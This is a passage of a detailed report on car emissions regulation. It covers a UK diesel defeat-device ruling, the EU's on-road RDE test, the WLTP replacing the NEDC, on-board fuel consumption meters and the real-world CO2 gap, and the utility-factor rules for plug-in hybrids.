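The coolant device shows how much a device's legality depends on its purpose. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that Cockerill found it unlawful although it had not made the emission controls less effective. Mercedes had already removed the device with an update in December 2015.

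Cockerill also set out what she would have decided under a wider definition of an illegal device. By the owners' count, which Constable reports, 12 of the 20 sample cars would then have contained one, instead of three. Most individual allegations would still have failed, partly because she took normal driving to mean temperatures of 3 to 30 °C and altitudes up to 600 metres. The owners had argued for a temperature range of −15 to 40 °C.

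Leigh Day (2026), a law firm acting for the owners, points out that the judge chose not to follow several leading decisions of the EU Court of Justice, which British courts have been allowed to do since Brexit. The same engine settings can therefore be illegal in France but lawful in England.

The narrow definition has the advantage of recognising that engineers have to choose some settings and that no engine works equally well at every temperature. But it makes legality depend on purpose, which outsiders can rarely establish. In this case, establishing the purpose took experts with access to the engine software, who restored the original settings, retested the cars and produced more than 10,000 pages of reports.

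In October 2026 the High Court refused the owners permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026), so they have to ask the Court of Appeal directly. Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) says they intend to. Constable suspended the planned damages trial for the other manufacturers but kept it for Mercedes, due to start on 26 October. Mercedes argues that drivers lost nothing and that it owes them nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

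### Testing on the road

The EU's main technical response was Real Driving Emissions (RDE), an on-road test that became part of type approval in 2017. A car fitted with a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) is driven on public roads in normal traffic, and its NOx must stay below a limit. The laboratory test remains, so a new model has to pass both. RDE sets no limit for CO2, and the EU later turned to meters built into cars to measure fuel use.

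A valid RDE trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes and covers roughly equal distances at urban speeds (up to 60 km/h), rural speeds (60 to 90 km/h) and motorway speeds (above 90 km/h, normally up to 145). Under the original rules, the temperature had to be between 0 and 30 °C and the altitude no higher than 700 metres. Testers could also drive in "extended" conditions, down to −7 °C, up to 35 °C or as high as 1,300 metres, but they then divided the emissions by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit.

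No two trips are the same, so engineers cannot tune a car to a known sequence of speeds. But they know the test's temperature and altitude limits, and software can measure both conditions.

The limit on the road is the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor. The Department for Transport describes the original plan, a factor of 2.1 from 2017 and then 1.5 by 2020. For a Euro 6 diesel this gives:

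- Factor 2.1: 80 × 2.1 = 168 mg/km
- Factor 1.5: 80 × 1.5 = 120 mg/km

The extra 0.5 in the second step was an allowance for measurement error, because portable equipment is less precise than laboratory equipment. The Commission reduced this allowance to 0.43 before the second step took effect, and to 0.10 in 2023, which lowered the limit to 88 mg/km.

A regulator can reasonably allow for measurement error when deciding whether a car has clearly failed. But errors occur in both directions, and a manufacturer that measures its own cars carefully can use part of the allowance for extra emissions. The original factor of 2.1 went well beyond measurement error and in effect gave the industry a transition period.

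Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court, arguing that the Commission had the power to design a test but not to relax a limit that the European Parliament and the member states had set. The EU's General Court agreed in 2018 and annulled the factors. In 2022 the Court of Justice overturned that decision because the cities had no standing to sue, without deciding whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

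Even under the lenient first factor, a car emitting the British programme's Euro 6 average of 500 mg/km of NOx would have had to cut its emissions by two thirds to reach 168 mg/km. The best cars in that programme already emitted less than twice the laboratory limit, so manufacturers had the technology before the law required it.

In extended conditions, the first factor allowed up to 269 mg/km (168 × 1.6). A trip at −10 °C or on a high mountain pass is not a valid RDE test, so no numerical limit applies there. Only the ban on defeat devices still applies, and British and EU courts interpret it differently.

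### Small changes to the test

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) propose a different check, which needs neither a view of the software nor a finding about anyone's intentions. They call it robust cleanness. If a car drives almost the same cycle as in the official test, it should emit almost the same amount of NOx. In simplified form:

if |v′(t) − v(t)| ≤ κᵢ at every moment t, then |N′ − N| ≤ κₒ

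v is the speed in the official cycle and N is the resulting NOx. v′ and N′ are the speed and NOx in the altered cycle. The thresholds, κᵢ for speed and κₒ for emissions, must be agreed in advance. Volkswagen's software would violate the condition because a slightly different drive could take the car outside the software's distance corridor and switch it into the high-NOx mode.

Biewer and colleagues set the speed threshold at 15 km/h. The British track test, run at 10 per cent above normal speed, adds at most 12 km/h and so stays within it. For emissions they allowed the same margins as RDE, 88 mg/km for a car from 2020 and 40 mg/km for one from 2021.

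The researchers applied the method to two Audi A6 diesels, a 2020 model and its 2021 successor. They recorded speed, acceleration and NOx on six road trips and used the recordings to predict emissions for any cycle, rather than driving altered cycles. A computer then searched up to 3,000 variations of the NEDC for the one with the largest predicted change in emissions.

| Car | Predicted NOx on the NEDC | Most extreme variation found | Change | Allowed |
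|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi A6, 2020 | 86 mg/km | 182 mg/km | 96 | 88 |
| Audi A6, 2021 | 9 mg/km | 11 mg/km | 2 | 40 |

The older car narrowly fails and the newer one passes easily, even after 100 searches. The older car had also exceeded the RDE limits in earlier work. Both figures for the newer car are far below the 500 mg/km that Euro 6 diesels averaged on British roads in 2016. These results show how clean a diesel from the RDE years could be, but two cars of one model cannot show how much RDE improved the whole fleet.

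These are predictions from a coarse method, which estimates NOx at a given moment by averaging all recorded values within 2 km/h and 2 m/s² of the speed and acceleration at that moment. The fastest acceleration in the NEDC is about 1 m/s², so the average mixes gentle driving with hard acceleration and would smooth out sudden jumps in NOx.

The prediction also ignores temperature and everything the car did earlier in the trip, although Volkswagen's software depended on both. On the road, a car with that software would mostly have run in its high-NOx mode, so the emissions predicted from the recordings would have been high for both the official and the altered cycle, and the difference between them would have disappeared. Catching such a car would require driving both cycles on a dynamometer. Biewer and colleagues left that step for later, and note that hire companies usually forbid customers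 to test their cars on a dynamometer.

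## What the WLTP changed, and the gap that remains

The on-road test addressed NOx. For fuel use and CO2, the EU kept laboratory testing but replaced the NEDC with the WLTP. The new test applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2018, and by 2020 the NEDC was no longer used for new registrations. The WLTP rules closed most of the loopholes manufacturers had used. They also raised the average combustion car's official figure by about a fifth, which roughly halved the gap between official and real-world figures without reducing the fuel cars burned.

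### Old levers, new rules

Engineers working under the United Nations built the WLTP's speed trace from recordings of ordinary driving in several countries. The table compares the two procedures for a normal passenger car.

| | NEDC | WLTP |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,180 seconds, 11 km | 1,800 seconds, 23 km |
| Average and top speed | 33 and 120 km/h | 46.5 and 131 km/h |
| Time at a standstill | 24% | 13% |
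| Simulated mass | basic car plus 100 kg, rounded to a step | car with its options and part of its load, no coarse steps |
| Tyre pressure on the track | often well above the advice to owners | lowest recommended |
| Slope of the track | up to 1.5% | up to 1%, and opposite runs must balance |
| Battery | full at the start, no correction | correction for any charge used |
| Temperature | 20 to 30 °C | 23 °C, with an EU correction to 14 °C |
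| Declared value | up to 4% below the measurement | no lower than the measurement |

The WLTP counts more of a car's weight than the NEDC did and no longer assigns it to widely spaced steps. For example, a car might weigh 1,400 kg with its driver, carry 50 kg of optional extras and be able to take a load of 450 kg. The NEDC ignored the extras and counted the car without its driver plus 100 kg. That made 1,425 kg, for which the rollers simulated 1,470 kg. Removing five kilograms from the car would have lowered the simulated weight by 110 kg, to the next step of 1,360 kg. The WLTP adds the extras, another 25 kg and 15 per cent of the load to the 1,400 kg, for a total of about 1,543 kg, and removing five kilograms lowers that total by only about five kilograms.

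On the test track, WLTP testers must set the wheels as far from parallel as the manufacturer's specification allows, whereas NEDC testers could set them as close to parallel as possible. The driver brakes once, moderately, before the warm-up, and nobody may adjust the brakes after that. The tyres must still have most of their tread.

Manufacturers can also no longer lower a car's official figure by testing the model on low-resistance tyres and selling the car with different ones. They test the least and most economical versions of a model, then calculate a figure for each car in between from its weight, air drag and tyre class. Ordering wide wheels therefore raises a car's official figure and, in many countries, its tax.

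In the laboratory, instruments track the current flowing in and out of the battery, and a correction removes the benefit of starting with a fully charged battery. A car with several driving modes must be tested in the mode it normally starts in. If it has no such mode, the official figure is the average of the results from its best and worst modes. These rules would have mattered for the BMW whose result depended heavily on its driving mode.

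### What stayed open

Air conditioning is still off during the test, and there are no hills, rain or headwinds. Manufacturers still know the cycle in advance and run many coast-downs on their own tracks. The WLTP even gives a skilled driver more to smooth out than the NEDC did, because its speed changes constantly.

Some of the WLTP's changes lower the measured figure. A cold engine adds about 80 grams in total, which is just over 7 g/km over the NEDC's 11 km but less than 3.5 g/km over the WLTP's 23 km. Idling falls from about 25 seconds per kilometre to 10, which lowers the figure by another 5 or 6 g/km for a diesel without stop-start. Both changes make the test more realistic and reduce the artificial advantage of stop-start systems.

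The higher speeds, the extra weight and the stricter preparation outweigh all this. For its impact assessments the European Commission assumed that WLTP figures for combustion cars would be 21 per cent above NEDC figures on average, and its Joint Research Centre later confirmed the ratio. With an NEDC gap of about 40 per cent, the expected gap under the new test was therefore:

1.40 / 1.21 = 1.157, or about 16 per cent

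### The years when a high figure paid

The changeover created a problem of its own. The CO2 targets for the years up to 2020 used NEDC figures, and nobody could fairly hold a manufacturer to 95 g/km on a test that gave results a fifth higher. The EU's answer was to give each WLTP-tested car a second, NEDC-equivalent figure, usually from a computer simulation called CO2MPAS, and to count that one until the end of 2020. Each manufacturer's new target for 2021 then came from the ratio between its two averages:

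WLTP target = WLTP average in 2020 × (NEDC target / NEDC average in 2020)

Suppose a manufacturer has an NEDC target of 95 g/km and averages 100 on the NEDC and 121 on the WLTP. Before an adjustment for weight, its new target is 121 × 0.95, or 115 g/km. If it declares WLTP figures 4.5 per cent higher for the same cars, its average is 126.4 and its target rises to 120. The fine is now €95 per car for each g/km over the target, so the extra 5 g/km could save the manufacturer up to about €490 per car.

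The gain could also have lasted for decades. The targets that followed are cuts from a 2021 baseline of 15 per cent for 2025, 55 per cent for 2030 and 100 per cent for 2035 (ICCT, 2025). An inflated baseline loosens every target except the last. Manufacturers therefore had a reason, for about three years, to report a low NEDC figure and a high WLTP figure for the same car.

In July 2018 the Commission circulated a paper reporting that some manufacturers were inflating their WLTP emissions values. Declared values were on average about 4.5 per cent above those measured in the same approval tests, and in some cases 13 per cent above. The paper also described tests that started with a partly empty battery or with stop-start switched off, both of which raise measured emissions.

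Part of the gap between declared and measured values has an innocent explanation. The WLTP accepts a declared value after a single test only if the measurement is at least 1 per cent below it, so a manufacturer that wants to avoid a second test will declare a little high. This explains a margin of 1 or 2 per cent but hardly one of 13 per cent, and it gives manufacturers no reason to drain the battery.

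To fix this, the Commission amended the conversion rules so that features such as stop-start had to be in the same state for both figures, and required manufacturers to report their measured values alongside the declared ones. The 2019 CO2 regulation then set the baseline for 2025 and later years using the measured values of cars registered in 2020. The baseline was 110.1 g/km, which gave targets of 93.6 g/km for 2025 and 49.5 g/km for 2030. The targets for 2021 to 2024 still used declared values, so any inflation left in the 2020 figures loosened those targets.

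This was a quick repair by the standards of the NEDC, partly because the Commission could see both the values manufacturers declared and the values they measured. It could spot a declared value 10 per cent above the measured one without needing large numbers of fuel logs.

Manufacturers also time their efforts to cut emissions around the targets. The EEA, the EU's environment agency, found that average official emissions of new cars rose slightly in 2024, the last year before stricter targets, as they had in 2019. Manufacturers do this by choosing which cars to sell and when, without tuning cars for the test.

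### A meter in every car

The other half of the reform was monitoring cars on the road. Since 2021, new cars with a combustion engine have had to include on-board fuel consumption monitoring (OBFCM), which records the fuel burnt and the distance driven over the car's lifetime. The monitor is usually software that adds up the amounts of fuel injected, which the engine's computer already controls.

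Garages read out the totals when a car comes in for service, and some models send them to the manufacturer wirelessly. Since May 2023, inspectors have also had to collect them at roadworthiness tests. Owners can refuse to share the data. The readings go to the EEA, which compares each car's real consumption with its official value. The EEA's newest dataset, from readings in 2024, covers 9.03 million cars from 58 manufacturers and 22 member states after cleaning. From 29 November 2026, new models under the Euro 7 standard must transmit their readings wirelessly, so collection should no longer have to wait for a garage visit.

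Europe now has fuel data for the first time from ordinary drivers who never chose to keep a log, but the manufacturer builds the meter that records it. The rules allow the meter an error of up to 5 per cent, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate this accuracy at type approval and in production checks. ICCT's *Coming back to reality* (2022) stresses that the whole scheme depends on it. If every meter read 5 per cent low, a true gap of 24 per cent would show up as 18. So far there is little sign that meters are reading low. TNO found early OBFCM results well in line with its own studies of Dutch fuel consumption, which do not rely on the car's computer. However, manufacturers currently gain little from a meter that reads low, and they would gain more if fines depended on the reading.

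### What the meters show

The European Commission published the first results in March 2024, for new cars registered in 2021. Manufacturers had reported data on 916,216 cars, about a tenth of that year's registrations, and 617,194 remained after data cleaning. More than a quarter of the reported cars were excluded because they had driven less than 500 km. For petrol and diesel cars together, the gap was 21.2 per cent, or about 1 to 1.5 litres per 100 km. The gap fell to 18.1 per cent when the Commission gave more weight to cars that drive further.

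The Commission called both figures compatible with the 16 per cent it had expected, though the higher one is not very close to it. The Commission also had a reason to distrust the higher figure. Few manufacturers collected data wirelessly in 2021, and those that did tended to do so in their larger models. The petrol and diesel cars in the sample were about 10 per cent heavier than the average new one, and heavy cars have larger gaps when measured in grams. Ford's German company and Mercedes-Benz together supplied 43 per cent of the final dataset.

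Two later studies used all the data for cars registered from 2021 to 2023. Suarez, Tansini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, analysed 7.7 million cars for the Joint Research Centre. Díaz and colleagues did the same for the ICCT in June 2026. They began with 12.5 million records and removed:

- 2.2 million that lacked key information or came from cars with less than 500 km
- 33,000 hybrids whose totals did not add up
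- 27,000 with implausible emissions, such as more than three times the official value
- 2.4 million older readings of cars that appeared more than once

That left a sample of 7.8 million cars. It covers 41 per cent of the combustion cars, excluding plug-in hybrids, registered in 2021, 32 per cent of those registered in 2022 and 13 per cent of those registered in 2023. Newer cars are underrepresented because fewer of them have been to a garage. Díaz and colleagues also recalculated the gap with the Joint Research Centre's method, so the estimates can be compared directly.

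| Petrol and diesel cars, without plug-in hybrids | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch of data, Commission's method | 21.2% | | |
| All data, Joint Research Centre's method | 18.5% | 18.9% | 22.9% |
| All data, weighted by registrations (ICCT) | 17.7% | 18.3% | 19.2% |

The first column suggests that the Commission's early sample overstated the gap by about 3 points. The appendix of the ICCT study shows why the figure in the last column is much higher in one row than in the other. Among the 19 largest makes, Renault and its sister brand Dacia account for nearly half of the 2023 cars in the sample but only a seventh of that year's registrations, and both have large gaps. Weighting by registrations removes most of the distortion, so 19 per cent is the better estimate. It is still uncertain, because the 2023 sample contains only 36 BMWs out of some 380,000 sold, and weighting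 cannot make up for having so few cars.

Drivers' own records on Spritmonitor.de show a smaller gap, about 11 to 12 per cent for the same three years. It rose by a similar amount, roughly 1.5 points, but stopped rising for 2024. Díaz and colleagues are not certain why the two sources differ, but the most likely reason is that the website lacks company cars. Company cars make up 60 per cent of new registrations and their gaps have typically been about 8 points larger, so their absence alone would account for 5 of the 5 to 7 points between the sources.

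The gap differs more between makes than it has changed over time. Over the three years, it averaged 9 per cent for Toyota, 13 for Suzuki, and 26 for both Renault and Fiat. Fiat's rose by 6 points in a single year. A buyer comparing the official figures for a Toyota and a Renault is therefore still comparing numbers with quite different errors.

In 2015 the ICCT and Element Energy forecast that the WLTP would reduce the gap to 23 per cent in 2020, but that manufacturers would learn the new test and widen it again to 31 per cent by 2025. The actual gap started below 23 per cent and has grown by less than a percentage point a year, about half the predicted pace. At the height of the NEDC years it grew by several points a year.

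### Did real emissions fall?

Between 2018 and 2023 the average official CO2 figure of new cars fell by 28 per cent, from 147 to 106 g/km. Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15 per cent. Most of the fall in real emissions came from electric cars, which count as zero. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average fell by 16 per cent and the real average by 1 per cent.

The last number is probably too pessimistic. For 2018, Díaz and colleagues estimated real emissions from Spritmonitor.de, which has few company cars. For 2021 onwards they used the meter data, which include company cars and show higher consumption. Part of the apparent lack of progress therefore comes from the change of data source. If the 2018 estimate is 3 to 6 per cent too low, as the differences between private and company cars suggest, real emissions from new cars fell by about 4 to 7 per cent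 excluding electric cars and 18 to 20 per cent including them. These corrections are rough, but they all make the estimated fall larger.

Even so, less than half of the official reduction in emissions from cars with combustion engines occurred in real-world driving. Some of the shortfall comes from plug-in hybrids, whose real emissions are several times higher than their extremely low official figures.

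An earlier ICCT comparison avoids both problems because it uses fuel logs for every year and leaves out plug-in hybrids. According to Clean Energy Wire (2024), official values in that comparison fell by about 7.3 per cent between 2018 and 2022, while on-road values fell by 2.3 per cent.

### How much of the rise is tuning?

That earlier study, by Dornoff and colleagues, found a much more worrying trend. The gap on Spritmonitor.de had grown from 7.7 per cent for 2018 cars to 14.1 per cent for 2022 cars, and seemed to be widening just as it had under the NEDC. The carmakers' association ACEA objected that the logs were "not fully representative" and that only the meters could settle the matter, as Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports.

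Data from the meters have since partly settled the dispute. They show a larger gap than the logs did, which weakens ACEA's case, but the gap has grown more slowly than the ICCT's earlier warning suggested. The logs now show a slower rise too. With the new conversion factors and weighting, the ICCT puts the Spritmonitor.de gap at about 8 per cent for 2018 and 12 per cent for 2023. That is an increase of 4 points over five years, compared with more than 6 points over four years in the earlier study.

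Much of what is left could come from the base years. If manufacturers declared WLTP values 4.5 per cent too high in 2018, the gap for that year looked smaller than it was. Taking the excess out gives:

1.08 × 1.045 = 1.129, or a gap of about 13 per cent

That is already as large as the gap in 2023. The same correction reduces the official improvement between 2018 and 2022 from 7.3 per cent to about 3 per cent, close to the 2.3 per cent on the road. On this reading, the gap appeared to grow because manufacturers stopped inflating their official figures once the base years were over, and those figures fell to where they should have been. Models approved before 2021 stay on sale for years, so the fall could easily have continued into 2023.

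This is only a rough calculation, because the 4.5 per cent comes from early approval tests and the cars people bought in 2018 may have had a smaller excess. The size of the gap in 2018 is also uncertain; the ICCT's first estimate, from about 500 cars, was 14 per cent. Still, the calculation means that a rising gap after 2018 is weak evidence of new tuning.

Outside influences such as speed limits, ethanol in petrol and air conditioning can widen or narrow the gap. Any of them could move the average by a point, and none has to do with how a manufacturer prepares a test car.

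There is some evidence that tuning has returned. The gap rose at most of the large makes, except Ford, Hyundai, Toyota and Suzuki, and since 2021 a low WLTP figure has again been worth money. A rise of 1.5 points is about what one would expect if engineers had begun to find weaknesses in the new test, but a small 2023 sample could also explain it. The OBFCM records identify make, model and year of registration, so researchers could use them to check again whether a model's gap jumps after a redesign, with far more cars than Spritmonitor.de had. For now, it is fair to conclude that the WLTP removed a large amount of tuning, but nobody has yet shown how much has come back.

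### Retesting cars in use

The EU has also fixed the weakness in enforcement that the NEDC years exposed. The 2019 regulation requires national authorities to repeat the official CO2 measurements on cars already in use and compare the results with the values on the cars' certificates. The Commission completed the detailed rules in 2023. Authorities must also look for any strategy that artificially improves a car's performance in the test, and they can use OBFCM data in the process. If the official value is found to be too low, the Commission corrects the manufacturer's average, which can lead to a fine.

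A check of this kind would have caught the road loads that Kadijk and Ligterink could not reproduce on ordinary cars. But because the retest uses the same cycle, it cannot detect when a car that legitimately achieves its WLTP figure does much worse on a motorway.

### Correcting for a growing gap

If real emissions drift away from official ones, EU law provides for a different remedy, a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's CO2 performance from 2030. By the end of 2026, the Commission has to publish a method and assess whether it is feasible. Its 2024 report mentioned other options, including changing the WLTP again or setting targets directly for real-world emissions.

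The principle is simple. Suppose a manufacturer's gap was 18 per cent in the reference year and has grown to 23, and its official average is 100 g/km. Its adjusted average would be:

100 × 1.23 / 1.18 = 104.2 g/km

If the manufacturer's target is 100 g/km, it now owes a fine for 4.2 g/km, or about €400 per car. Lowering the test figure without lowering real fuel use would no longer save the manufacturer money. The mechanism penalises only growth in the gap, which does more damage than a constant gap. The ICCT proposes going further, by starting in 2027 and tightening later targets enough to make up for the excess CO2 emitted before the correction began.

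A mechanism that measures growth from a reference year rewards a manufacturer for having a large gap in that year, just as the changeover rewarded high WLTP figures in 2020. It also holds manufacturers responsible for the effects of speed limits, fuel blends and customers' habits. For example, a brand's gap would grow if it sold more cars to company drivers, even if its engineering stayed the same. Comparing each manufacturer with the fleet average would cancel out influences that affect everyone, but it would not catch the whole industry tuning its cars to the test at the same pace. The mechanism would also make money depend on readings from meters that the manufacturers build, so independent checks of those meters would be much more important than they are today.

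None of these objections is fatal, and the current arrangement has a larger flaw, which is that the EU measures the gap in millions of cars and does nothing with the result. But the politics have become less favourable. The method was still pending in June 2026 and seems not to have appeared by early December. Meanwhile, the EU is revising the standards that the mechanism would serve. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026) reports that in early November the European Parliament's environment committee voted by 48 to 30 to lower the 2035 target for cars from a 100 per cent cut to 87.5 per cent. A target below 100 per cent keeps combustion engines on sale, so accurate emissions figures would still be needed. At the end of November the Commission proposed delaying until 2030 a correction for certain plug-in hybrids that was due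 to take effect that week, according to Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*.

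## Plug-in hybrids and the assumed share of electric driving

A plug-in hybrid has a combustion engine and a battery that its owner can charge from the mains. Under the WLTP, technicians start with a full battery and repeat the cycle until it is empty, then test the car again with the battery empty. The first part is called battery-depleting mode. To combine the two results into one official figure, the rules weight them by the utility factor (UF), the share of distance they assume the car will drive in that mode:

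official CO2 = UF × (CO2 in battery-depleting mode) + (1 − UF) × (CO2 with the battery empty)

The laboratory measures both CO2 values, but the utility factor comes from a curve in the regulation, which depends on the car's electric range. Suppose a car emits nothing in battery-depleting mode and 150 g/km with the battery empty:

- Assumed share of 80 per cent: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 150 = 30 g/km
- Real share of 30 per cent: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 150 = 105 g/km

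The gap is (105 − 30) / 30, or 250 per cent, nearly seven times the ICCT's current estimate of 37 per cent for the peak of the NEDC years. It would arise even if both laboratory tests were flawless.

### What the meters recorded

Data from the fuel meters in new cars show that real plug-in hybrids do even worse than this example. The table gives the average gaps that Díaz and colleagues calculated from these data for each year's new cars.

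| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plug-in hybrids | 265% | 323% | 401% |
| Petrol | 257% | 318% | 387% |
| Diesel | 370% | 427% | 736% |
| Mercedes | 329% | 413% | 614% |

A gap of 401 per cent means that the cars emitted five times their official figure. The last two rows overlap because Mercedes made nearly all the diesel plug-in hybrids. Among large makes with enough data, only Ford's gap narrowed in 2023, from 332 to 323 per cent. Including plug-in hybrids raises the average gap for all combustion cars from 18 to 47 per cent, and Volvo's to 163 per cent.

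The 2023 figures cover only 16 per cent of that year's plug-in hybrids. The method of averaging also matters much more for these cars than for ordinary ones. Suppose two cars both emit 135 g/km on the road but have official figures of 15 and 45 g/km. Their gaps are 800 and 200 per cent, which average 500 per cent, but the gap is 350 per cent if measured against their average official figure of 30 g/km. Díaz and colleagues average the gaps of individual cars, which gives the higher result.

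*Regulatory adjustments needed for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (Plötz, Gnann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI and its partners, puts the gap at about 300 per cent for cars from all three years combined. This figure is the better guide to the effect on the CO2 targets, because those apply to average emissions in grams.

Plötz and colleagues find that plug-in hybrids burn 5.9 litres per 100 km on the road, about 16 per cent less than the 7.0 litres for new combustion cars. Navas Gohlke and Gimbert (2025), in *Smoke screen*, a report for Transport & Environment, calculate a similar CO2 saving of 19 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the official figures.

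### Why the gap grew

Between 2021 and 2023, according to Navas Gohlke and Gimbert, the average electric range of new plug-in hybrids grew by 25 per cent and their official emissions fell by 26 per cent. Their emissions on the road rose by 5 per cent. The cars from 2021 emitted 3.5 times their official figure, so for 2023 these changes give:

3.5 × 1.05 / 0.74 = 4.97

If road emissions had stayed the same, the ratio would still have reached 4.7, so nearly all of its growth came from the fall in the official figure.

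A longer electric range gives a car a higher utility factor, and when the factor is already high, a small increase cuts the official emissions figure by a large proportion. If the assumed electric share for the example car rises from 80 to 85 per cent, its official figure falls by a quarter, from 30 to 22.5 g/km. If its driver charges no more than before, real emissions stay at 105 g/km and the gap widens from 250 to 367 per cent of the official figure.

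Navas Gohlke and Gimbert find that real emissions fall with range up to a point, as one would expect if bigger batteries lead to more electric driving, but that this pattern does not hold among long-range models. Transport & Environment's *Still smoking* (2026) attributes the widening gap between real and official emissions largely to heavier, more powerful long-range cars whose electric motors are too weak for them. For cars from 2024, it puts real emissions at nearly six times the official figure. The pseudonymous analyst LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*, gives that year's averages as 24 g/km in official figures and 145 g/km on the road.

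### Drivers who do not charge, and engines that do not stop

Navas Gohlke and Gimbert contrast an average utility factor of 84 per cent with a measured electric share of 27 per cent, which counts only distance driven with the engine off. Measured by energy instead, the electric share is 31 per cent. But the utility factor weights driving modes, and the engine can also run in battery-depleting mode. The closest real counterpart to the 84 per cent is therefore the share of distance driven in that mode, which was 41 per cent.

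The official emissions figures contain two separate errors. The cars spend far less time in battery-depleting mode than regulators assume, mainly because owners charge them too rarely. They also emit far more in that mode, about 68 g/km on the road against an estimated 8 g/km in the test. The table shows how each error affects average emissions. Its figures are based on 169 g/km with the battery empty, which corresponds to the 7.4 litres per 100 km that Plötz and colleagues found on the road.

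| | Share in battery-depleting mode | CO2 in that mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the rules assume | 84% | 8 g/km | 34 g/km |
| Real share only | 41% | 8 g/km | 103 g/km |
| Real emissions only | 84% | 68 g/km | 84 g/km |
| Both real | 41% | 68 g/km | 128 g/km |

The last figure is a little below the measured average of 135 g/km, perhaps because some drivers use the engine to recharge the battery, which burns extra fuel. The assumption about charging is the larger error, but the error about the engine would by itself put emissions at more than double the official figure, even if every owner charged as often as the rules assume. Each error's share of the gap depends on which is corrected first, so claims that "most" of the gap comes from drivers need some care.

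The engine runs because many of these cars cannot accelerate hard, climb or drive fast on the electric motor alone. Navas Gohlke and Gimbert find emissions in battery-depleting mode of around 45 g/km for cars whose motor has about 90 per cent of the engine's power, and 105 g/km for cars whose motor has about half. Cars with relatively weak motors may also differ in weight and in how people drive them, so motor power may not explain the whole difference.

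According to Plötz and colleagues, the rules require a minimum share of the energy in this mode to come from the battery over a WLTP cycle, but set no minimum share of the distance to be driven with the engine off. A car can meet that requirement on a fairly gentle cycle and still burn 2.8 litres per 100 km in this mode on the road. Charging more often does not lower the average below that level.

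Although drivers control the charging, manufacturers choose the electric motor. They have little incentive to fit a more powerful one, because the official figure already counts the car's emissions in battery-depleting mode as only 8 g/km. Extending the electric range would lower that figure much more.

### What the manufacturer gains

The fleet targets reward manufacturers for selling cars that have a gap, although they do not cause the gap in any individual car. For a manufacturer above its target, counting the example car at 30 g/km instead of 105 saves 75 × €95, or €7,125, in fines, regardless of how often the owner charges it.

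Under the NEDC, manufacturers had to prepare each test car to get a result better than ordinary use would give, and they gained much less than they do with plug-in hybrids, for which the regulation itself assumes a high share of electric driving. Navas Gohlke and Gimbert estimate that without the planned corrections to the utility factor, manufacturers could meet their targets with battery-electric cars making up 45 per cent of sales instead of 58. For manufacturers that concentrate on plug-in hybrids, they estimate that 32 per cent would be enough.

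Buyers pay for part of this. The same report estimates that fuel costs them over €500 a year more than the official figures imply.

### The industry's defence

The German carmakers' association VDA proposed in 2025 to weaken the corrections and to keep plug-in hybrids on sale after 2035. Its president, Hildegard Müller, says leaving the factor unchanged would help suppliers in particular and keep the cars attractive to consumers (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). Volkswagen and others want more flexible targets because Chinese rivals are gaining ground in Europe with cheaper electric cars and hybrids.

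These arguments are about costs and competition, not the accuracy of the meter readings. They might justify a looser target, but regulators could set one without using official figures that are wrong by a factor of four.

A more relevant defence is that manufacturers cannot make people plug in their cars. That is true, and it would be a good objection to fining manufacturers for their customers' habits, but the utility factor gives them credit for charging that never takes place. The industry can also point out that most of the meter data come from older models with shorter ranges, and Transport & Environment itself thinks that better range and efficiency could bring emissions below 50 g/km by 2030. So far, however, the gap is larger for 2024 cars than for their predecessors.

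### The corrections of 2025 and 2027

The EU decided to correct the utility factor in two steps. The first applied to newly approved models from 2025 and to existing ones from 2026. The second, usually called the 2027 correction, was brought forward to 29 November 2026 for new models.

Both steps change a single number in the curve, a scaling distance called dn. The curve depends on the electric range divided by dn, so a larger dn gives every car the utility factor that a shorter-range car had before. Raising dn from 800 to 2,200 km gives a car with a 70 km range the factor that a 25 km car used to have (70 × 800 / 2,200). Raising it to 4,260 km gives the same car the factor that a 13 km car had at 800 km.

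The table shows the assumed share for a 70 km car under each rule. The last two columns give two groups' calculations of the gap that the cars from 2021 to 2023 would have had.

| Rule | dn | Assumed share | Gap, Plötz and colleagues | Gap, Navas Gohlke and Gimbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 800 km | over 80% | 308% | nearly 300% |
| 2025 | 2,200 km | 54% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 2027 | 4,260 km | 34% | 40% | 18% |

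The two groups agree on the first two rules but not on the third. If Navas Gohlke and Gimbert are right, the 2027 factor would bring plug-in hybrids level with ordinary combustion cars. Plötz and colleagues think this would take a dn of about 7,200 km, although their other methods give 4,700 to 5,900 km and gaps of 25 to 35 per cent.

Neither calculation is a forecast, because manufacturers respond to the new curve. Transport & Environment reports that in models upgraded since the 2025 correction, longer electric ranges have offset three quarters of the resulting rise in official CO2. The group presents this as proof that carmakers can cope with the corrections. A new gap could equally be opening, if the longer ranges lower the official figure more than emissions on the road. A fixed curve cannot show whether this is happening, so both groups want it updated regularly from the meter data.

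### The proposed freeze

On 28 November 2026, one day before the second correction was due, the European Commission proposed to postpone it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km, which would keep the 2025 factor until then. The Commission says the delay gives manufacturers time to invest and encourages longer ranges, and it promises regular updates based on real driving from 2030.

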